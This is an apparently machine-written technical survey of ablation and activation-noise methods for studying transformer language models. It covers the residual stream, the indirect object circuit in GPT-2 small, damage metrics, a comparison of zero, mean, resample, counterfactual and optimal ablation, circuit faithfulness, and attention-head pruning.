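# Ablation and activation noise as ways to find modular and sensitive parts of transformer language models

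## The parts of a transformer and what it means to disable one

Ablation means switching off one part of a trained neural network and measuring how the output changes. Noise injection instead adds random numbers to the part's output. Researchers use both methods on large language models because training produces billions of numbers without showing what each one does. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's computation by studying its parts. Most current language models are transformers, whose parts are connected in a way that lets the model keep running when one is disabled.

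### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a good model should rank "John" among the most likely entries. The example model here is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. It is tiny by present standards, which is part of why researchers study it.

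A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has fourteen, counting the comma. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds another vector for the token's position. The sum is the start of the token's residual stream, a vector that each layer updates. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

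Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network"). Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position $j$ up to $i$, and then adds up what it copies from each:

$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

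Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ are linear functions of the stream, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights, $a_{ij}$, determine where the head copies from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two are separable.

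An MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the values of the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the block's output as $\sum_u n_u w_u$, where $n_u$ is the value of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is a fixed vector learned in training. Each neuron therefore moves the stream along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

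Before each block, a normalisation step subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models skip the subtraction.

Heads and MLP blocks never overwrite the stream. They add to it. At the last layer, therefore, the stream at each position is a plain sum:

$$x^{\text{final}}=x^{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell,h}\mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}+\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}$$

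A final normalisation and an unembedding matrix turn this vector into one score, the logit $z_v$, for each vocabulary entry $v$. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, $p(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_w e^{z_w}$. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the architecture this way.

### Why the computation survives a missing part

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing a component removes one term from a sum. The stream keeps the same dimension and still contains everything earlier components added, and later components process the altered sum. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, zeroing a layer would leave the next one with no information about the input.

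A toy case shows what goes missing. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, no MLP blocks and no normalisation, and suppose the heads simply multiply the stream by matrices $A$ and $B$. The first head turns $x$ into $x+xA$. The second adds $(x+xA)B$, so the final stream is

$$x+xA+xB+xAB$$

Each term is a path from input to output. Setting $A$ to zero leaves $x+xB$. This removes the first head's own contribution, $xA$, and also $xAB$, the portion of the second head's output that depended on the first. The damage from an ablation therefore combines a part's direct effect on the output with its effect through everything downstream. In real models, normalisation also divides by the size of the whole vector, so removing one term slightly rescales the others.

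To disable a single head, the code must zero its output before it is mixed with the others. Most software joins the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, $W_O$, which mixes them. Zeroing a head-sized slice after that step removes part of every head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

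### Lesion logic

The reasoning behind ablation comes from neurology. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces it from Broca and Wernicke in the 19th century to patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus has a crucial role in acquiring memories. In this method, researchers damage a part or find it already damaged, observe the deficit, and infer the part's role. *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, explains that interfering with a region supports a causal claim, whereas recording its activity can only show that the region and a behaviour vary together.

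Disabling part of a model is a better controlled experiment than studying a brain lesion. The same weights can process the same prompt twice, once intact and once with the part disabled, with nothing else changed. A patient may have had small strokes or other impairments before the lesion, and nobody can observe what that patient would have been like without it.

Ferrando and colleagues state this in the language of causal graphs. The nodes of the graph are the model's computations and the edges carry activations, an activation being the vector that a component outputs for a given input. An experimenter forces one node to a chosen value $\tilde h$, lets everything after it recompute, and compares outputs:

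$$\text{effect}=\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\;f(x\mid do(h=\tilde h))\big)$$

In an ablation, $\tilde h$ is a value that does not depend on the current input, such as zero or an average (the choice matters a good deal and has its own section). In noise injection, $\tilde h=h+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ random, so the normal activation is still present. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish hard interventions, which replace a node's mechanism with a constant, from soft ones, which replace it with another function. Ablation is a hard intervention and added noise fits the soft kind, though Geiger and colleagues list noise among the common ablations. They also point out that ablation, like a lesion study, can show that a model uses some concept but not how.

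### The indirect object task

Many later experiments use a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built its prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each prompt introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops before naming the receiver. In the example prompt above, which is of this type, the right answer is "John", the name that appears only once.

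Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small, at each step looking for heads that influenced the ones they had already found. They found 26 heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", record that "Mary" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and mark the repetition |
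| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "Mary", attend to the word after the first, giving the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "Mary" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "John" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the reverse, lowering the logit of "John" |
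| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying once the name movers are ablated |

Evidence other than ablation also supports these roles. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser degree, the name itself. The account covers only attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks largely unexplained.

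### Four measures of damage

Let $p$ be the intact model's next-token probabilities, $q$ those of the damaged model, and $y$ the correct token. The loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct token, so over $N$ predictions the change in loss is

$$\Delta L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_i(y_i)}{q_i(y_i)}$$

KL divergence compares the entire distributions and needs no correct answer:

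$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Logit difference compares the right answer with one chosen wrong answer $w$. The softmax denominators cancel, so it equals a log ratio of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LD}=z_y-z_w=\log\frac{q(y)}{q(w)}$$

Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token comes out on top:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_v q_i(v)=y_i\big]$$

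These can disagree badly, as in this invented example with a four-word vocabulary, natural logarithms, and three ablations of the same model.

| | John | Mary | the | her | Change in loss | KL | Logit difference | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – | 3.18 | John |
| Ablation A | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.68 | 3.18 | John |
| Ablation B | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 3.07 | the |
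| Ablation C | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.47 | John |

Ablation A has the largest KL divergence of the three but leaves the top answer, the loss and the logit difference unchanged, because it only shifted probability among words irrelevant to choosing between the names. Ablation B changed the output very little, but it made "the" slightly more probable than "John", so accuracy on this prompt fell from 100% to zero. Ablation C did the most harm to the model's ability to tell giver from receiver, but this harm doesn't show up in the loss or accuracy.

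Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, with a mean difference of 3.56. The right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the task, presumably because it requires the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

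Accuracy is also a poor measure of an ablation's effect when the model already scores near 0% or 100%. Huang tested GPT-2 small on simple addition, where it scored 0.0%, so no ablation could lower the score. The model scored 99.5% on copying a repeated word sequence, where a large drop in confidence could leave every answer unchanged. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied smoothly on both tasks.

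Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference most when measures conflict. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and, apart from the effect of normalisation, this adds directly to the logit difference. Probability is not additive in this way. Raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that measuring probability can therefore hide a head's effect. They altered IOI prompts so that the originally correct name had a probability of about 0.03, then restored single heads to their normal activations. Restoring the negative name mover 11.10 should have lowered that probability, but it could fall by only 0.03, too little to meet their detection threshold. They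 did detect the head when they used logit difference. Logit difference can also mislead, because crude damage can increase it by hurting the wrong answer more than the right one.

Whatever the measure, a large effect from ablation means little without a random control, which is the damage from ablating the same number of randomly chosen components. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which zeroes groups of heads and scores the result by logit difference, draws five random sets for each group size. Huang picked the five most important heads for copying on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, against 0.029 for random heads. But ablating these heads also hurt addition, and the extra harm to copying was not clearly larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). These heads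 therefore matter for copying, but they may not be specific to it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and sensitivity

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it while the rest of the model is intact. A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives with everything else disabled, or returns when an experimenter restores that set in a model that was failing.

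A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both inputs, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. If either input is enough for C, restoring one repairs the behaviour, and ablating only one has no visible effect. Someone who ablated components one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither A nor B contributes to the behaviour.

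GPT-2 small has this second structure in several places. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although these heads do most of the copying in the intact model. They could remove almost any single MLP block and keep good performance, but removing every MLP block after the first destroyed it. To test sufficiency, they ablated everything except their 26 heads and the MLP blocks, and the remaining model kept 87% of the logit difference.

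Neurologists face a harder version of the same problem. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses whether a region still counts as necessary if symptoms last only until surviving circuitry adapts. The word "sufficient" can also mislead. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, a sufficient lesion is one that is enough to cause the deficit, which is a much weaker claim than that the region alone could produce the behaviour.

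Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a disturbance of a given size. Noise injection measures sensitivity, which can differ from necessity. A head that writes almost nothing on some task is unnecessary for that task, but replacing its output with large random vectors would severely disrupt later layers. A head that sends one strong, coarse signal may be necessary and still tolerate a lot of noise, because the signal remains detectable. The terms are not used consistently. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for copying in activations from an altered prompt, which involves no random numbers, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes its zeroing of heads both as a question about necessity and as a "sensitivity test".

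## What to put in place of a removed activation

Later layers of a transformer always receive some value from every component, so an experimenter who removes an activation has to choose a replacement. The replacement can affect the result more than the choice of component does. Li and Janson (2024) found in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that zeroing the typical component of GPT-2 small does about nine times as much damage on the indirect object task as replacing it with the least harmful constant.

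### Five replacements

Let $h(x)$ be the component's normal activation on prompt $x$, and let $f_a(x)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$. Let $D$ be the set of prompts for the task, and let $L$ measure how far the altered output is from the model's normal output.

| Method | Replacement $a$ | What the damage reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Loss of everything the component writes, including anything it writes on every prompt |
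| Mean | $\mathbb E_{X'\sim D}[h(X')]$ | Loss of the variation around the component's average |
| Resample | $h(X')$, with $X'$ drawn from $D$ independently of $x$ | Receiving an output that belongs to some other prompt |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt | Loss of the one detail in which the two prompts differ |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a\mathbb E_{X\sim D}\,L(f_a(X),f(X))$ | Loss of the component's information about the prompt, given the most helpful constant |

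On the prompt about Mary, John and the apple, zeroing a name mover head removes its push towards "John" along with anything it does on all such prompts, such as favouring names in general. Replacing the head's output with its average over many IOI prompts removes the push towards "John" but keeps the general effect. If a resampled activation comes from a prompt whose answer is "Sarah", it would push the model towards "Sarah". For counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson follow earlier work in keeping the sentence and replacing the names with random new ones.

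A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the dataset used to compute the average. Averaging over IOI prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, while averaging over ordinary web text preserves much less of it, which makes it closer in that respect to zero ablation.

There are practical traps too. Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts, separately at each token position. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so an average taken there could reveal which prompt the model is reading. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. No formula gives the optimal constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When zeroing a component, they spare the padding token at the start of the text. Its activation is the same for every prompt, and heads often attend to it when nothing else is relevant. (Many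 models also keep very large, nearly constant activations there, which a later section covers.)

### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt $x$ that the model would have used, while spoofing adds wrong information. Spoofing may cause later layers to process $x$ as if it were a different prompt. The wrong information may also conflict with information from other components, which can leave the model off-distribution, in an internal state unlike any it produced during training.

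Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the model lost that information, a sensible output would be a probability of 0.5 for each label. The KL divergence from its original, certain answer would then be $\log 2$, about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite, even though the component carries the same information in both cases.

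Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement still carries information about the original prompt. Adding Gaussian noise is also partial, since the original activation is still part of the sum.

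Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, so deletion cannot explain why one total method would do more damage than another. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing. By this reasoning, the least harmful total method gives the cleanest measure of what the component contributed.

A common argument for resample and counterfactual ablation is that they only use activations the component actually produces. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite this as a reason to base the evaluations in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, on counterfactual inputs. Li and Janson think the argument is too simple. A model's activations nearly determine one another, so replacing one with a value that is normal by itself still creates a combination the model has never produced. Some off-distribution states are also harmless, because later layers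 process the replacement just as they would have processed the original.

A developer could reduce spoofing by training the model with dropout, which zeroes random activations, so that the model learns to treat a zero as "missing". But this would produce a different model from the one under study. Dropout would also encourage redundant computation across several components, making each computation harder to locate.

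### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can do less damage than optimal ablation. Write $g(a)$ for the average loss when the experimenter uses the constant $a$ on every prompt:

$$g(a)=\mathbb E_{X}\,L(f_a(X),f(X))$$

The loss compares the altered model with the intact one, so the intact model has zero loss and $g(a)$ is also the gap in loss between the two models. The constant $a^*$ minimises $g$ by definition, and the optimal gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}}=g(a^*)$.

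Any other total method draws its replacement $A$ from some distribution, independently of $X$. To find its gap, average first over prompts with $A$ held fixed, and then over $A$:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_A\Big[\mathbb E_X\big[L(f_A(X),f(X))\mid A\big]\Big]=\mathbb E_A[g(A)]\;\ge\;g(a^*)=\Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The middle step holds because $A$ is independent of the prompt. Fixing $A$ does not change which prompts are likely, so the inner average still runs over all of $D$ and equals $g(A)$. The inequality holds because an average of $g$ cannot be lower than its minimum.

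The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt, so fixing the replacement narrows down the prompts in the inner average. In the extreme case, the replacement is the original activation and the gap is zero. The result also assumes the exact minimum, which gradient descent only approximates. It establishes that the optimal gap is the smallest, but not that the smallest gap is the right definition of importance. Li and Janson concede that they have no fully precise definition of importance.

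### Two toy cases

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the loss is the squared difference between the altered and intact outputs.

In the first case, the model outputs the component's value. Zeroing it gives errors of 4 and 6, for an average squared error of $(16+36)/2=26$. Mean ablation replaces the value with 5, which is always off by 1, so the average squared error is 1. A resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, for an average squared error of 2. The optimal constant here is the mean, so optimal ablation also gives 1.

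When the model passes a value through unchanged, the measured damage is the variance for mean ablation (1), twice the variance for resample ablation (2), and the variance plus the square of the mean for zero ablation ($1+25$). Nearly all of the damage from zeroing here comes from the distance between the component's mean and zero, which has nothing to do with telling inputs apart. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the rest of the computation is linear in the activation, with coefficients that do not depend on the activation.

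In the second case, the model outputs $(a-5)^2$, where $a$ is the component's value. The output is 1 whether $a$ is 4 or 6, so the model doesn't use the difference between them. Setting $a$ to zero changes the output to 25, a squared error of $24^2=576$. Setting it to its mean, 5, which the component never takes, changes the output to 0. Resample ablation leaves the output at 1, as does optimal ablation, which can use either 4 or 6.

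| Model's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 26 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| $(a-5)^2$ | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the counterfactual column, each input is matched with one that has the other value, so the replacement is always wrong. In the first case, it therefore does twice as much damage as resampling.

Real networks contain components like the one in the second case. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose activations cluster around two nonzero values. The average of such a neuron's activations can fall between the two clusters, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

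### The gap on indirect object prompts

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time, using six methods on each. They measured the damage as KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The sixth method, counterfactual mean, replaces an activation with its average over prompts with random names.

| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
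|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By the reasoning above, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component, and about two-thirds when the replacement is the mean. The rank correlation of 0.590 shows that zeroing also changes which components look important. If zeroing inflated every gap by the same factor, the inflation would matter little, because the ranking would stay the same.

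Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation for comparison because it was the most careful earlier method and keeps spoofing low by changing only a few words, but it is not the ground truth. For the median component it nearly agrees with optimal ablation, yet its average gap is more than eight times as large, so a minority of components must account for most of the disagreement.

Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to tune the constant on the task, so the constant can do any part of the component's work that is the same on every prompt. A small optimal gap therefore shows only that the model can do without the component's prompt-specific information, not that the component does nothing. Some spoofing can also remain, because if a component normally sends a strong, exact signal, there may be no constant that later layers treat as "unknown".

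Li and Janson also acknowledge that, when they isolate a circuit this way, the constants might activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small weaken this argument, because they are such a mechanism.

### Where zero and mean ablation agree

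The toy rule suggests that zero and mean ablation should give similar results when a component's average is close to zero. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons, the individual numbers in a head's output before the matrix $W_O$, have values spread symmetrically around zero. They ablated a random half of these neurons in several models and compared zero, mean, resample and "peak" ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value.

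Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly when intact, 51.3% after peak ablation, 49.7% after mean ablation and 48.0% after zero ablation. Replacing activations with ones taken from random or machine-generated text left accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0%. No method was best in every model. In a vision transformer, zero, mean and peak ablation were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons switched off, accuracy was highest with zero ablation (11.2%) and only 6.4% with peak ablation.

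Zero and mean ablation show similar agreement in more recent models when the ablation removes large groups of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For each task, they removed together all the heads and MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10% for importance on at least half of the prompts. The accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For groups of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they ranked the neurons.

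The largest differences between zero and mean replacement appeared in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. With one of the two ranking methods, removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy more than a random control did. The extra drop was 48–49% of the original accuracy when the replacement was zero and 36–39% when it was the mean. Li and Subramani's main conclusions held under both replacements. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports similar drops under both for five heads that matter for school mathematics.

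Mean and zero ablation may agree on how much removing a group of heads harms a model but disagree on how well that group works alone. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, usually uses mean ablation and repeats its tests with zero ablation. Scores for how well a selected set of heads performs with all other heads ablated varied more under zero ablation. In Llama 3B, one comparison set kept 69.9% of the model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, although zeroing that set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, such scores can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

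Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean can also have opposite effects. In 2026 an independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. One feature became active when a word appeared for the second time. Over 2,000 test sequences, zeroing head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%.

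The researcher had half-drafted an account of a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation, and then concluded that the circuit did not exist. Zeroing may have pushed the model off-distribution, or the feature may depend on a constant part of the head's output, which the mean preserves. The mean may also have carried some of the "repeat" signal, because every test sequence contained a repeated word. Averaging over text without repeats would help to separate these explanations. The two methods do not always disagree, since another feature fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6. The result covers one layer of one model, without resample ablation.

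### Verdicts on published circuits

A circuit is a set of components, often with specified connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour on that task that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, for example, has a faithfulness of 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much circuit faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method. The replacement value is one of six choices they identify. The others are how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, which token positions to alter, whether to destroy a behaviour or restore it, and whether to target the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier projects and found that no two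 had made the same six choices.

The 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at the token positions where each head was supposed to act. The score was lower when Miller and colleagues used resampled activations, and also when they ablated at every position. When they ablated connections instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit separated the two names more strongly than the complete model did. This difference matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads.

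The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two prompts have logit differences of 1 and 7 in the full model and 3 and 4 in the circuit. The ratio of the averages is $3.5/4$, or 87.5%. The average of the two ratios, 300% and 57%, is 179%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios also gave a much higher score. They also found that scores varied greatly between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

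Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model, and its connections scored much better under mean ablation than under resampling. The other, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the entire model left accuracy near 33%, which is chance. Resampling left it at 0%, because each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that wrong answer. The isolated circuit also scored 0% under resampling, which is a clear case of spoofing. This does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the whole mechanism.

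Li and Janson found that how good a hand-built circuit looks for its size also depends on the ablation method. They searched automatically for circuits better than the one Wang and colleagues had built by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a gap only 29% smaller than the hand-built circuit's. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% smaller. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuit probably does contain the important parts, and that its gap is larger under the other methods because of spoofing by the parts outside it. That is plausible, but the tuned constants outside the circuit could also be making up for parts it lacks.

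### Whether the question settles the method

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation method is specified. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the machinery that makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the aim is to explain how the model chooses the right name once it is going to produce one.

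One test used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, so the true mechanism was known. One of these models outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". A connection from its input to its attention head carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing this connection removes the positions and breaks the model, but resampling it from another input changes nothing because the positions are identical. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

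An earlier project scored search algorithms that relied on resampling by comparing their results with the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues compared the results with the resampling circuit instead and made all three algorithms ablate connections. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits in trained models using counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, then scored every circuit using counterfactual ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where 0 is a perfect score, the counterfactual search scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and the optimal 0.30. They expected the counterfactual search to win because the evaluation used the same kind of ablation. Their benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where the score measures how well a method picks out the true connections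 and 1 is perfect. On that model, the counterfactual search scored 0.73, below the mean at 0.78 and the optimal at 0.77. These differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that much of the counterfactual search's advantage on GPT-2 small came from using the same ablation as the evaluation.

The question narrows the choice of method but does not settle it. A researcher who decides to use a counterfactual still has to choose the matched prompt, and that choice changes the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the matched IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to score the right name above a random name. The question also does not determine how many prompts to average over, or whether to average before dividing. A method can suit the question in principle and still give a wrong answer. In the second toy case, for example, mean ablation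 shows damage from losing a variation that the model never uses.

Counterfactual ablation works best when the two prompts match word for word except at the detail of interest. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" shifts every later word by one position, so each later position receives an activation that belongs to a different word. Broad behaviours such as correct grammar may have no matched prompts at all. Optimal ablation does not need matched prompts. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson used one constant per component for all positions after the initial padding token and still obtained smaller gaps than the methods that depend on position.

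## Removing attention heads

Most models have few enough attention heads to test one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 1,024.

### Gates, scores and rankings

To switch heads on and off, an experimenter gives each one a gate and multiplies its output by the gate before that output joins the stream. If $x_\ell$ is the stream entering the attention block of layer $\ell$, the stream leaving it is

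$$x_\ell'=x_\ell+\sum_{h} g_{\ell,h}\,\mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}(x_\ell),\qquad g_{\ell,h}\in\{0,1\}$$

Multiplying each head's output by a gate $g$ leaves the model unchanged when every gate is 1 and zeroes a head's output when its gate is 0. Mean ablation replaces $g\,\mathrm{head}$ with $g\,\mathrm{head}+(1-g)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the head's average output.

A model with $N$ heads has $2^N$ gate settings, far too many to try. Researchers therefore score every head, rank the heads, ablate the top $k$ together, and compare the damage with a random control. Let $P(f)$ be the intact model's performance and $P(f_H)$ its performance with the set $H$ ablated. The damage is $\Delta(H)=P(f)-P(f_H)$, and the part that random removal does not explain is

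$$\Delta(H)-\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\Delta(R_i)$$

where each of the $r$ random sets $R_i$ has as many heads as $H$.

The ranking of heads depends heavily on what the scores measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored heads in four small models by how much mean-ablating each one raised the loss on school mathematics problems. The loss on the final answer's tokens was already close to zero before ablation, because the models had written the answer at the end of their reasoning and could easily repeat it whichever head was missing. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total score, and the order of the others was nearly arbitrary.

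Mishra then pruned (permanently removed) heads, starting with those that scored lowest. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, ranking heads by answer tokens left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than ranking them by reasoning tokens. Results for the two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show which ranking worked better.

### From dispensable heads to induction heads

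Two papers from 2019 influenced later work. Michel, Levy and Neubig asked whether sixteen heads are really better than one, and Voita and colleagues concluded that specialised heads matter most and the rest can be pruned. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this early work as showing that heads are often redundant and that a model needs only some of them to perform well.

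That conclusion does not hold for every model and task. Even when Mishra removed the least important heads first, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, held steady at first, then dropped steeply and had halved by the time 12–15% of the heads were gone. These models may tolerate the loss of heads less well because they write out long chains of reasoning, in which an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

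In 2022 attention turned from how many heads a model needs to what particular heads do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head looks back to the word that followed "cat" last time and makes "sat" more likely. They defined an induction head by two properties, which they tested on repeated sequences of random tokens:

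- It attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one.
- It raises the logit of the token it attends to.

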